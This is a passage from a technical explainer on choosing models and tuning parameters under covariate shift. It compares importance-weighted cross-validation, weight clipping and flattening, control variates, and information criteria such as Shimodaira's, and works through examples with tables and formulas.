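| Choice of exponent | Average error over the 14 sets | Better than baseline | Worse than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted baseline | 19.6% | – | – |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 19.1% | 3 sets | 2 sets |
| IWCV | 18.9% | 5 sets | 1 set |
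| Oracle selection | 18.2% | 8 sets | 0 sets |

Even the oracle gained only 1.4 percentage points on average, and IWCV gained about half of that. Most of IWCV's gain came from one person, whose three data sets improved by 2.0 to 5.0 points, but ordinary cross-validation did exactly as well on those sets. IWCV did better than ordinary cross-validation on three other sets and never did worse, but the differences were 1.3, 0.6 and 1.3 points, which is one or two test trials each.

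IWCV chose $\gamma = 0$, no correction, on eight of the 14 sets. On the one set where it did worse than the baseline, it chose 0.9 when the best exponent was 0.5. Sugiyama and colleagues observe that, for a given person, weighting tended to help on sets with larger estimated shift. Across people, the size of the shift was a poor predictor of whether weighting helped. The two sets with the largest shifts both came from the fourth person, and the oracle gained 1.3 points on one and nothing on the other.

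The births study gives a similar result. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between each method's error on 2024 births and the error of the best method in the same run. IWCV had a smaller gap than the unweighted fit at all four sample sizes, but by at most 0.0003 squared kilograms. With 50 labelled births, the gap was 0.0110 for IWCV, 0.0112 for the unweighted fit and 0.0142 for the fully weighted fit. The main benefit of selection here was avoiding the larger error of full weighting.

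### A ridge penalty that weighting seemed unable to find

An experiment in Kouw and Loog's *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) seems to contradict the proof. They fitted an unweighted ridge classifier to 100 source points from two classes with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, and made the target classes wider. They then chose the penalty using source validation, weighted validation with the true weights, and target labels. They conclude that weighted validation moves the penalty in the right direction but not far enough, even with the true weights.

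As Kouw and Loog describe the simulation, however, the target classes keep their means while their variance grows to $v$. The log-odds of the two classes at an input $x$ are $2x$ in the source but would be $2x/v$ in the target. The distribution of the output given the input therefore changes, and weighting the inputs cannot correct for that. The last two columns of the table are large-sample calculations of the best penalty, one for true covariate shift and one for this change in the classes. Values of $\lambda$ are on Kouw and Loog's scale, where the penalty term is added to a sum over 100 points instead of an average.

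| Target class variance | Source validation | Weighted validation, true weights | Target labels | Calculated, covariate shift | Calculated, classes widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 102 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 207 | 72 | 200 |
| 4 | 4 | 77 | 296 | 100 | 300 |

Weighted validation came close to the best penalty for covariate shift and fell somewhat short only for the widest target. The penalties chosen with target labels match the widened classes almost exactly. So for these three targets, the shortfall probably comes mostly from a broken assumption and only slightly from the method. Results for target classes narrower than the source classes do not follow this pattern. The shortfall still matters in practice, because nothing in the unlabelled data would have revealed the problem.

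Errors in the weights made the choice of penalty even worse. With a target variance of 4, KLIEP weights led to an average penalty of 17, and kernel mean matching led to −14, which is in the wrong direction. Kouw and Loog also tried every pairing of four hospitals in a heart-disease data set, training on one hospital and testing on another. In seven of the twelve pairings, the best penalty for the target was 500, the largest they tried. Weighted validation chose an average penalty of at most 44, whichever weight estimator they used. Nobody knows whether covariate shift holds between those hospitals.

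### Weighting the fit and weighting the score

Importance weights can be used when fitting candidate models and when scoring them, and people often treat these as one decision. Only weights in the fit change the models themselves; weights in the score affect how the analyst compares them. IWCV specifies only the score, so it can be used with any kind of fit.

In the ridge example, the unweighted fit at its best penalty has a target excess error of 0.024. If the analyst also uses the full weights in the ridge fit, the best penalty is between 8 and 9, and the excess error there is 0.108, barely below the 0.110 from predicting zero. Weighting the fit makes kind 2 count more relative to the penalty, so a penalty large enough to shrink the noisy second coefficient much also shrinks the strong first coefficient almost to zero. The model is correctly specified, so there was no misspecification bias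 for the weights to remove.

The reverse is true for the misspecified model that predicts a single constant, because fully weighting the fit removes most of its excess error on the target distribution when data are plentiful. An analyst who doesn't know which situation applies can include both weighted and unweighted fits among the candidates and choose the one with the best weighted score.

That score must use the full weight $w(x)$ for every candidate. Scoring a fit that used exponent $\gamma$ with weights $w(x)^\gamma$ evaluates each candidate on a different distribution. For the constant model with unlimited data, this gives scores of 2.274 at $\gamma = 0$, 1.393 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 2.274 at $\gamma = 1$. The middle score is lowest only because its weights average 0.57 instead of 1. If the analyst divides by the average weight, the two endpoints still tie, although one has nine times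 the target excess error of the other.

Coleman, Kaufeld and colleagues (2019), in *Locally Optimized Random Forests*, object that a score with full weights has the same instability that the smaller exponent was meant to avoid, and they prefer to fix the exponent before any tuning. That makes the fit more stable, but the data can then no longer be used to learn how much correction the model needs.

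Software can leave the validation score unweighted without the user noticing, even when the user supplies importance weights. In the Python library scikit-learn, the function for tuning a ridge penalty accepts sample weights, but according to the *RidgeCV* documentation, they enter the validation score only with leave-one-out cross-validation, the default. An analyst who switches to five folds still gets a weighted fit, but the score then estimates source risk. In R, the tidymodels packages distinguish frequency weights, which count repeated observations, from importance weights. Only frequency weights are passed to the performance measures, according to tidymodels' *Determine if case weights should be passed on to yardstick*, so importance weights change the fit but leave the score unweighted.

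scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* shows how to weight the score but not the fit, or to pass different weights to each, though the feature is experimental and off by default. The Python library skada has a ready-made weighted scorer, *ImportanceWeightedScorer*. By default, it estimates the weights with kernel density estimation, which works badly with many input variables, so it is usually worth supplying a different estimator.

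### Weighted out-of-bag error for random forests

A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. A resample drawn with replacement leaves out about 37% of the observations. The trees grown without a given observation, about 184 in a forest of 500, can therefore predict it. The average loss of these predictions, the out-of-bag error, is a validation score that requires no extra fitting. As the number of trees grows, it approaches the leave-one-out cross-validation error.

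It has the same fault as ordinary cross-validation under covariate shift, and the same remedy works. Let $\hat f_{-i}$ be the average of the trees that did not see observation $i$. Coleman and colleagues define the weighted out-of-bag error as

$$\mathrm{OOB}_w = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\hat f_{-i}(x_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the score. The analyst computes the score for each setting of the forest, such as the number of inputs that each split may consider, and keeps the setting with the lowest score. Coleman and colleagues prove that the score converges to the forest's out-of-bag error under the target distribution as the sample and the number of trees grow. The main conditions are that the weight estimates become accurate everywhere and that the errors on different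 observations become uncorrelated.

In their own method, the weights also affect how each tree splits the data and what it predicts. That choice is again separate from how the score is computed, so the weighted error can also be used to tune an ordinary forest.

Their application is forecasting power cuts in hurricanes, from 5,015 county records covering 17 storms. To show the problem, they tuned ordinary forests by unweighted out-of-bag error on 16 storms and predicted the remaining one. For Hurricane Matthew, outage forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6, and 89% of counties fell inside the 80% forecast intervals. For Hurricane Irma, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 25, and only 37% of counties fell inside the intervals. Weighting may be unable to fix part of this gap. A county left out of a tree's resample usually has neighbours from the same storm in it,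 so the out-of-bag error measures prediction within storms already in the training data, and the condition that errors are uncorrelated is doubtful.

Correlation within groups also changes which forest is best. Young and Bühlmann (2025), in *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference*, adjust a forest's internal weights for this correlation, choosing them to minimise error on target inputs the user specifies. They find that choosing the weights by likelihood or ordinary cross-validation can give arbitrarily poor predictions under covariate shift.

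## When a few large weights decide the score

An importance-weighted score is unbiased, but an analyst has only one sample. If a few observations carry most of the weight, a candidate may have the lowest score by chance.

### How the weights determine the noise

Take a fixed model with target risk $R_T$ and score it on $n$ held-out source observations with known weights. The variance of the score is

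$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2L^2] - R_T^2\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_T[w(x)L^2] - R_T^2\Big).$$

The second form follows from the importance-weighting identity. It differs from the formula for $n$ labelled target observations only by the factor $w(x)$, so the weights directly scale the variance (Kouw and Loog, 2017, *On reducing sampling variance in covariate shift using control variates*).

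The effective sample size summarises this effect in one number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when one observation has all the weight. *Importance sampling for weighted binary random matrices with specified margins* (2013) calls it a rough diagnostic and says that, for well-behaved functions, $n$ weighted observations are worth about $n_{\text{eff}}$ drawn directly from the target. It does not depend on the losses, but *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the accuracy of a weighted average also depends on where the averaged function is large.

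In the toy regression problem of Sugiyama and colleagues, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is 14.9, so the 150 training points are about as informative as ten target observations. Weighted cross-validation still came close to the oracle, because the candidates' target errors differed so much that even a noisy score could separate them.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, relate the variance of the score to the second-order Rényi divergence of the target from the source, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The exponential of this divergence, $d_2$, equals the average squared weight $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. $d_2$ is 1 when the distributions are the same, and the variance of the weights is $d_2 - 1$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of the score is at most $(d_2 - R_T^2)/n$.

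For $k$ fixed candidates and a largest weight $M$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ no candidate's target risk exceeds its score by more than

$$\frac{2M\log(k/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The weights in the two-kinds ridge example have $M = 10$ and $d_2 = 9.1$. With five candidates, 110 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.15, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The margin falls to 0.1 at about 9,000 observations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the noise in a given problem is usually smaller.

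Unbounded weights are not always a problem. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with equal variance and means 0 and 0.05. The weight grows without limit as $x$ increases, but it is large only where both distributions have almost no probability, and $d_2$ is just 1.0025.

A source much narrower than the target is far worse. For normal distributions, $d_2$ is infinite unless the source standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues consider a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10. The weight of the most extreme of $n$ source observations then grows as $n^{0.99}$, so collecting more data hardly reduces its influence. In their simulations, importance-weighted classifiers had error rates near 50% even with 5,000 training points when the source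 standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's. They learned well when it was 0.75 times the target's.

Small shifts in many inputs have a similar effect. If twenty independent normal inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, $d_2$ is $e^5$, or 148, and 1,000 observations have an effective sample size of about seven. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the variance overstates how much data a weighted average needs. They show that the required number is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is $e^{2.5}$, or 12, give or take a factor of about nine. That is the number needed to get the average roughly right, but choosing between similar candidates requires much more precision.

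### The noise in the two-kinds example

Suppose the analyst has fitted the ridge candidates to the 110 training points and scores them on a separate held-out set with the same make-up, 100 observations of kind 1 with weight 0.1 and 10 of kind 2 with weight 10. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{(100\times0.1 + 10\times10)^2}{100\times0.1^2 + 10\times10^2} = \frac{12{,}100}{1{,}001} \approx 12.1.$$

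The best penalty for the target is $\lambda = 0.3$, and ordinary cross-validation favours $\lambda = 0.1$. Let $a$ be the prediction with $\lambda = 0.1$ at some input and $b$ the prediction with $\lambda = 0.3$. The difference between their squared errors is

$$(y-a)^2 - (y-b)^2 = (b-a)(2y-a-b).$$

Once the models are fitted, only $y$ is random, so the difference has variance $4\sigma^2(b-a)^2$, which is $8.8(b-a)^2$ here.

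1. For kind 2, the two penalties multiply the least-squares coefficient by 0.5 and 0.25. The average square of that coefficient is $0.1^2 + 0.2 = 0.21$, so $(b-a)^2$ averages $1.1 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.21 = 0.0144$, and the variance is 0.127.
2. For kind 1, the multipliers are 0.909 and 0.769. The same calculation gives 0.0219 for $(b-a)^2$ and a variance of 0.193.
3. The variance of the weighted average difference is $(100 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.193 + 10 \times 10^2 \times 0.127)/110^2 = 0.0105$, so its standard deviation is 0.103.

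The true difference in target risk is 0.030, less than a third of that. More than 99% of the variance comes from the ten observations of kind 2.

If the noise is normal and both the training and the held-out outputs vary, the weighted score selects $\lambda = 0.1$ about 45% of the time, compared with about 75% for an unweighted score on the same observations. Weighting therefore replaces a systematic error with a nearly random choice, which is a small improvement.

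Here is the same calculation for the other candidates. The last column shows how many held-out observations are needed for the true gap to be twice the standard deviation.

| $\lambda = 0.3$ compared with | True gap in target risk | Standard deviation of measured gap | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.011 | 0.066 | 16,000 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.030 | 0.103 | 5,000 |
| Always predict zero | 0.085 | 0.105 | 660 |
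| Least squares | 0.177 | 0.308 | 1,300 |

Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.9, but most of that noise is common to all the candidates and cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from another. The relevant error bar is therefore the one for the difference.

In very small samples, the score's distribution is also skewed. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, drew 10,000 validation sets from a source with three quarters of the target's standard deviation. They used each set to tune a parameter added to the slope of a linear classifier. The best value of this parameter is 0.28. With two observations per set, about two thirds of the sets underestimated the target risk and led to values about 1 too high. The other sets overestimated the risk, often by a lot, and led to values about 2 too low. The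 effect almost disappeared with 32 observations per set. The weights in this problem are mild, so a sample with heavier weights probably needs more observations.

### Normalising the weights

The simplest remedy is to divide the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, so that no observation has a weight above 1. The score is no longer exactly unbiased, but Cortes and colleagues show that normalised and ordinary weights are close with high probability when $d_2$ is finite.

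Normalising the weights makes the score a better estimate of target risk but does not help with selection, because rescaling every candidate's score by the same factor does not change their ranking.

Normalising each fold separately can change the ranking of the models, usually for the worse. A fold with no kind 2 observations contributes a plain average of kind 1 losses, which is an ordinary source score. If three of the ten folds are like this, kind 1's share of the total score rises from one eleventh to about a third. Pooling all the held-out losses and normalising once is safer.

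### Clipping and flattening

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap itself. This lowers the variance, but the score then gives too little weight to the inputs most typical of the target. The table shows how clipping changes the comparison between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, with the weights rescaled afterward to average 1.

| Cap | Effective sample size | Expected gap in favour of $\lambda = 0.3$ | Standard deviation | Gap divided by standard deviation |
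|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (largest weight 10) | 12 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.024 | 0.094 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 36 | −0.003 | 0.060 | −0.05 |

Capping the weights at 1 makes the choice of penalty worse, even though it triples the effective sample size. The ten observations of kind 2 supply almost all of the score's noise and almost all of its information about the target. Clipping reduces both and gives more influence to kind 1, which favours the smaller penalty. The effective sample size alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether clipping improved the score.

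Flattening raises every weight to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 gives each kind 2 observation ten times the weight of a kind 1 observation, the same ratio as a cap of 1, so it also favours $\lambda = 0.1$. Using one power for all candidates compares them on the same distribution, but one that lies somewhere between source and target. Flattening is easier to justify in the fit, where the aim is a stable estimate and the result can be checked with a separate score. Zhang and colleagues note that the best power there depends on the size of the shift, the noise, the accuracy of the weights and the degree of misspecification, none of which the analyst knows.

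Clipping works better when the largest weights are wrong or the weights have infinite variance. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), weighted averages with infinite-variance weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, and clipping the weights or smoothing the largest ones made the averages steadier. Hou and Xia found that clipping steadied a weighted kernel regression over 200 simulated data sets in which the source inputs were centred on −1 and the target inputs on 1. But when Cortes and colleagues clipped weights they knew exactly, performance didn't change until the clipping reached the largest 1%, and then it got worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights reflect the true ratio of the densities.

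### Subtracting a control variate

A control variate is a quantity that is correlated with an estimate and has a known average. If it comes out above that average in a sample, the estimate is probably too high as well, and the analyst can subtract a correction. Kouw and Loog use the weights themselves, which average 1 over the source. Their score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[w_iL_i - c\,(w_i - 1)\big].$$

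The added term has expected value zero, so the score is unbiased for any fixed $c$. Its variance, multiplied by $n$, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(wL) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(wL, w) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(wL, w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)},$$

and the variance that remains is $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(wL)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight. In practice the analyst estimates $c^*$ from the same data, which introduces a small bias. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the same correction for deep networks.

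If the held-out set in the two-kinds example is drawn at random, the number of kind 2 observations varies around ten. The control variate removes the noise from this variation. For $\lambda = 0.3$, $\rho^2$ is 0.31, and the control variate reduces the standard deviation of the score from 1.09 to 0.90.

The correction hardly improves the comparison between candidates. The best coefficient is a covariance with the loss, so the coefficient for a difference in losses is the difference between the two coefficients. Subtracting one corrected score from another therefore gives the same result as correcting the measured gap directly. For $\lambda = 0.1$ against $\lambda = 0.3$, the weighted difference in losses has a $\rho^2$ of only 0.01, and the standard deviation of the gap stays at 0.103.

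Kouw and Loog found larger benefits in some settings. They reduced the ionosphere data, a set of radar measurements, to two dimensions and drew 50 source points around the centre, varying how tightly the points were concentrated. They then used each score to select one of 100 ridge penalties. At every setting, the corrected score gave a target risk equal to or lower than that of the plain weighted score. The gain was largest where source and target differed most, and it disappeared once the source points covered the whole data set.

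A later version of the paper, *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, written with Krijthe, repeated the experiment on 100,000 simulated data sets and separately examined the 10% with the most variable weights. The plain weighted score did worse on those data sets, and the corrected score was more robust. With weights from kernel mean matching or KLIEP, the corrected score also had a lower average risk over all data sets. On data about ozone levels, every difference was significant, with p-values of $10^{-50}$ or smaller. With so many repetitions, even a tiny improvement would be significant, so these small p-values don't imply large improvements.

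The correction also assumes that the weights average 1 over the source. If missing overlap or poor estimates make the average differ from 1, the added term shifts the candidates' scores by different amounts.

### Keeping the baseline unless the gain is clear

In addition to the remedies so far, which change the score, an analyst can require a candidate to beat the baseline by more than the noise in the score.

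Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, show why this may be necessary. Off-policy learning uses the records of one decision rule, such as a system that recommends products, to train a better one. Its scores weight each record by how much more often the new rule would have taken the recorded action. In terms of losses, they prove that for an unbiased score

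$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest score}] \;\le\; \text{lowest true risk} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{true risk of the selected candidate}].$$

In one simulation, an automatic adaptive search tried 1,000 settings and scored each on the same 1,000 validation records. When the existing rule was already good, the search returned a setting that was significantly worse than that rule, although its unbiased validation score was much better. A random search did better because it was less likely to keep returning to overrated settings.

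Covariate shift is a milder case because all candidates share the same weights, so much of the noise cancels when their scores are compared. The same selection effect remains, and it grows with the number of candidates.

To apply the rule, the analyst computes $g_i = w_i(L_i^{\text{baseline}} - L_i^{\text{candidate}})$ for every held-out observation. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the average of the $g_i$ exceeds its standard error, or twice its standard error for more caution.

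This caution can lead the analyst to reject a better model. In the two-kinds example, ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.3$ has a lower target risk than predicting zero in about 98% of training sets. A rule that requires a margin of one standard error adopts it in only about 60% of cases, and a margin of two in about 40%. If the analyst uses least squares as the baseline instead of predicting zero, the rule usually keeps it, although least squares has the highest target risk of the ridge candidates.

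### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning sign is a single held-out observation with a large share of the total weight. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) reports this largest share alongside the effective sample size. In the two-kinds example, the largest share is 9%, and ten observations have almost all the weight. In the toy regression problem, one point with a weight near the maximum of 29 would have about 19% of the total in a sample of 150.

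Both numbers can be falsely reassuring because they describe only the weights in the sample. A random held-out set of 20 observations from the two-kinds source has a 15% chance of containing no kind 2 inputs. Every weight is then 0.1 and the effective sample size is 20, even though the score contains no information about kind 2, which makes up most of the target. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.1 instead of 1. For similar reasons, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on a variance estimated from the sample, and their warning also weakens the case for the one-standard-error rule.

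Another sign is that the selected candidate changes when the analyst repeats cross-validation with a different random seed or drops one fold. If the selected penalties range from 0.03 to 1, the score has not determined the penalty. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence about reliability, because every split reuses the same ten important observations. For a more direct test that needs no refitting, the analyst can resample the held-out observations with replacement, keeping each one's weight and its loss under every candidate, and count how often each candidate has the lowest score. A candidate that wins in only half of the resamples is not a reliable choice.

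## Information criteria and model averaging for shifted test inputs

Cross-validation needs several fits, each on less than the full sample. An information criterion needs only one fit on all the data, and adds a correction for optimism to the loss on those same data. The best-known example is the Akaike information criterion, which equals minus twice the log-likelihood (the log probability the fitted model assigns to the observed outputs) plus twice the number of parameters. It estimates how well the model would predict new outputs from the source distribution, so under covariate shift it corrects for optimism but not for shift bias.

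### Weighting the fitted loss

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, adapted the criterion to models fitted with importance weights. Let $\hat\theta_\gamma$ be the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood when each observation has weight $w(x)^\gamma$, and let $s$ be the gradient of an observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. The criterion is

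$$-2\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat\theta_\gamma) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_\gamma H_\gamma^{-1}\big),$$

where $K_\gamma$ is the source average of $w^{1+\gamma}ss^\top$ and $H_\gamma$ is the source average of $w^\gamma$ times the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood.

Weighting the log-likelihood corrects the shift bias, and the trace corrects the optimism. The power $1+\gamma$ arises because an observation's noise affects the fit in proportion to $w^\gamma$, and the score then multiplies the resulting error by $w$.

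For least squares with constant noise variance $\sigma^2$, the corresponding score in units of squared error is

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i w_i^{1+\gamma}\,h_i^\top\Big(\sum_j w_j^\gamma h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of model terms for observation $i$. If all the weights are 1, the correction is $2\sigma^2p/n$, the same as Efron's formula. When the model may be misspecified, the general formula uses squared residuals in place of $\sigma^2$.

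The model that predicts a single constant for the two-kinds data shows the effect. The table gives averages over training sets of 110 points, with a known noise variance of 2.2.

| Weight exponent | Weighted training error | Correction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0$ | 2.850 | 0.040 | 2.890 |
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 2.281 | 0.202 | 2.483 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 2.092 | 0.364 | 2.456 |

The sums equal the target risks. Full correction is still the best of the three exponents, but its lead over $\gamma=0.5$ shrinks from 0.189 to 0.027. If the noise variance were above about 2.7, $\gamma=0.5$ would be best, and the corrected score would on average be lowest there. Weighted training error would still be lowest at $\gamma=1$.

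The correction has the same form as the gap that Dæhlen and colleagues derived between training error and leave-one-out cross-validation. Their result covers any smooth loss averaged over one sample, so it should also cover a weighted loss on source data. In large samples with few parameters, Shimodaira's criterion is then close to leave-one-out IWCV but needs only one fit per candidate. Kyoto University's *LSIC HOME PAGE* offers S programs that choose least-squares weights this way; the first version dates from December 1997.

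The analyst has to work out $K_\gamma$ and $H_\gamma$ for each model. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, avoid this step for Bayesian models, which describe uncertainty about the parameters by a posterior distribution. They raise each observation's likelihood to the power $w^\gamma$, draw many parameter values from the resulting posterior, and compute

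$$-\frac1n\sum_i w_i\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big] + \frac1n\sum_i w_i^{1+\gamma}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{post}}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big].$$

The variance of each observation's log-likelihood across the draws replaces the matrix calculation. In large samples the posterior covariance of the parameters is about $H_\gamma^{-1}/n$, so these variances add up to the trace in Shimodaira's formula.

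Iba and Yano prove that the criterion is also nearly unbiased for models whose posterior is far from normal, such as small neural networks. They tested it on 50 source observations with known weights. For a straight-line model, the criterion stayed close to the target error as the exponent varied, while the unweighted version did not change correctly with the exponent. For a network with one hidden unit, using the criterion to choose an exponent from 0, 0.5 and 1 gave an average target error close to the lowest possible.

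### Choosing the length of a variable search

Counting parameters is not enough when an algorithm has searched thousands of variables for the few it keeps, because the search itself adapts to the noise. Cao, Imori and Ing (2025), in *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria*, study a greedy search that adds one variable at a time to a linear model and refits it by weighted least squares. Their weights are importance weights, capped and rescaled to average 1. The criterion selects the number of steps $k$ that minimises

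$$\big(1 + c\,(k+1)\,\delta^2\big)\,\hat\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma_k^2$ is the weighted average squared residual after $k$ steps and $c$ is a constant.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how extreme the weights are. If the target average of $w^q$ is finite for some $q>1$, then $\delta^2=\log(p)/n$, where $p$ is the number of variables available. (At $q=1$ this average is the $d_2$ of Cortes and colleagues.) With heavier weights, the penalty grows. For 5,000 variables and 1,000 observations, $\delta^2$ is 0.0085 when the average is finite for some $q>1$, and about 0.042, ignoring a logarithmic factor, when only the average of $\sqrt{w}$ is finite.

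After $m$ steps the target error, measured from the best linear predictor, is at most of order

$$m^{-(1+2\xi)} + m\,\delta^2.$$

Each added variable lowers the squared bias and raises the variance. The number $\xi\ge0$, which is unknown in practice, describes how quickly the true coefficients decay. The best number of steps is of order $\delta^{-1/(1+\xi)}$, which gives an error of order $\delta^{(1+2\xi)/(1+\xi)}$. Cao and colleagues prove that the number of steps the criterion chooses achieves this error rate without knowledge of $\xi$. The result also holds for estimated weights if their errors are small enough. The theorem requires the constant $c$ to be "sufficiently large" but gives no value.

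If the full linear model is correctly specified, an unweighted search with an unweighted criterion is enough. The importance weights then don't have to satisfy any condition, and the penalty uses $\log(p)/n$ however heavy they are. The error reaches the fast rate if the source and target means and covariances also differ only by a bounded amount; otherwise the proven rate is slower. With $\xi=1$ and the sample sizes above, the fast rate is about 0.03 and the slower rate about 0.09, up to constants.

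These results are consistent with the harm from source tuning in the ridge example, because a rate describes how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, not how large it is at 110 observations.

### Using the target inputs directly

The criteria so far use target inputs only to estimate the weights. For linear regression, the inputs can do more. Write the fitted coefficients as $\hat\theta = Ly$, let $\theta^*$ be the best coefficients for the target, and let $\Sigma_T$ again be the target average of $h(x)h(x)^\top$. Apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, the target risk is

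$$\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_T\hat\theta - 2\,\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_T\theta^*.$$

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate $\Sigma_T$, so only $\theta^*$ is missing. Sugiyama and Müller (2005), in *Input-dependent estimation of generalization error under covariate shift*, replace it with the fully weighted estimate $\hat\theta_1=L_1y$. Both estimates contain the same noise, which makes their product too large on average by $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_TLL_1^\top)$, so the estimator adds back twice that amount:

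$$\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_T\hat\theta - 2\,\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_T\hat\theta_1 + 2\hat\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_TLL_1^\top\big).$$

The estimator is unbiased in finite samples if the true function belongs to the model, and unbiased in the limit otherwise. The importance weights affect only the reference estimate $\hat\theta_1$, which is as unstable as any fully weighted fit. The estimator applies only to squared error, so it does not estimate a classifier's error rate.

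In the two-kinds ridge example, with exact weights and a known noise variance, this estimator equals, apart from a constant, the weighted training error plus its correction, so both methods rank the penalties identically in every training set.

| Candidate | Weighted training error | Correction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 1.998 | 0.404 | 2.402 |
| $\lambda=0.03$ | 2.009 | 0.312 | 2.321 |
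| $\lambda=0.1$ | 2.051 | 0.204 | 2.255 |
| $\lambda=0.3$ | 2.122 | 0.103 | 2.225 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 2.197 | 0.038 | 2.235 |

On average, the corrected score identifies the best penalty, $\lambda=0.3$. It ranks $\lambda=0.1$ above $\lambda=0.3$ in about 23% of individual training sets, compared with about 45% for a weighted score on 110 additional held-out observations. However, its mistakes do more harm. When the ten points of kind 2 give a large second coefficient, the criterion treats it as signal and shrinks it less, and weak shrinkage does the most damage in those training sets. When the choice is between these two penalties only, the average target excess error is about 0.05 with the criterion and 0.03 with the held-out score, so an analyst with extra labelled data would do better to hold them out here.

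Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, do without importance weights altogether. Their method simulates the whole task at the actual test inputs:

1. Fit a model to the training data.
2. Use the fitted model to generate artificial outputs at the training inputs and at the test inputs.
3. Refit on the artificial training outputs and measure the loss on the artificial test outputs.
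4. Repeat many times and average the losses.

A second version separates optimism from shift bias. It estimates the error at the training inputs with a standard correction, and uses the simulation only for the difference between the test and training inputs. For least squares with a correct model, no simulation is needed, because the expected target error given the training inputs is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}\Sigma_T\big),$$

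where $\hat\Sigma_S$ is the training average of $h(x)h(x)^\top$. The trace has the same form as in the bound of Ge and colleagues, and in the two-kinds example the formula gives the target risk of least squares, 2.402.

In simulations with 100 training observations and shifted, rescaled test inputs, cross-validation's estimate of the true error of least squares was off by 77% on average, while both versions of the new method were off by about 6%. For a lasso fit with 50 inputs, where some coefficients are set exactly to zero, cross-validation was off by 48%, the direct-simulation version by 12% and the second version by 6%.

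Xu and Tibshirani also used 1,887 yearly records of violent crime in US states. When they grouped similar states together to make training and test inputs as different as possible, cross-validation estimated prediction error with a mean squared error of 0.90, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for their method. With random splits, where no shift is expected, the methods were about equally accurate.

The method uses no weights, so it can still be computed when source and target barely overlap, but its result then relies on the fitted model being right where there are no data. In the logistic regression simulations, no method came close to the true error when the model was also badly misspecified.

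Penalties also shrink the coefficients, so the artificial data generated from them have too little signal. Xu and Tibshirani correct for this by rescaling the estimate or by generating data from a less shrunken fit. Too little shrinkage is also harmful. In the two-kinds example, if the data are generated from the least-squares fit, the second coefficient has an average square of 0.21 instead of the true 0.01, and the method would then favour $\lambda=0.1$ over $\lambda=0.3$ on average. The experiments measure how accurately the method estimates the error of a given procedure, not how well it chooses between procedures.

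### Averaging over the weight exponent

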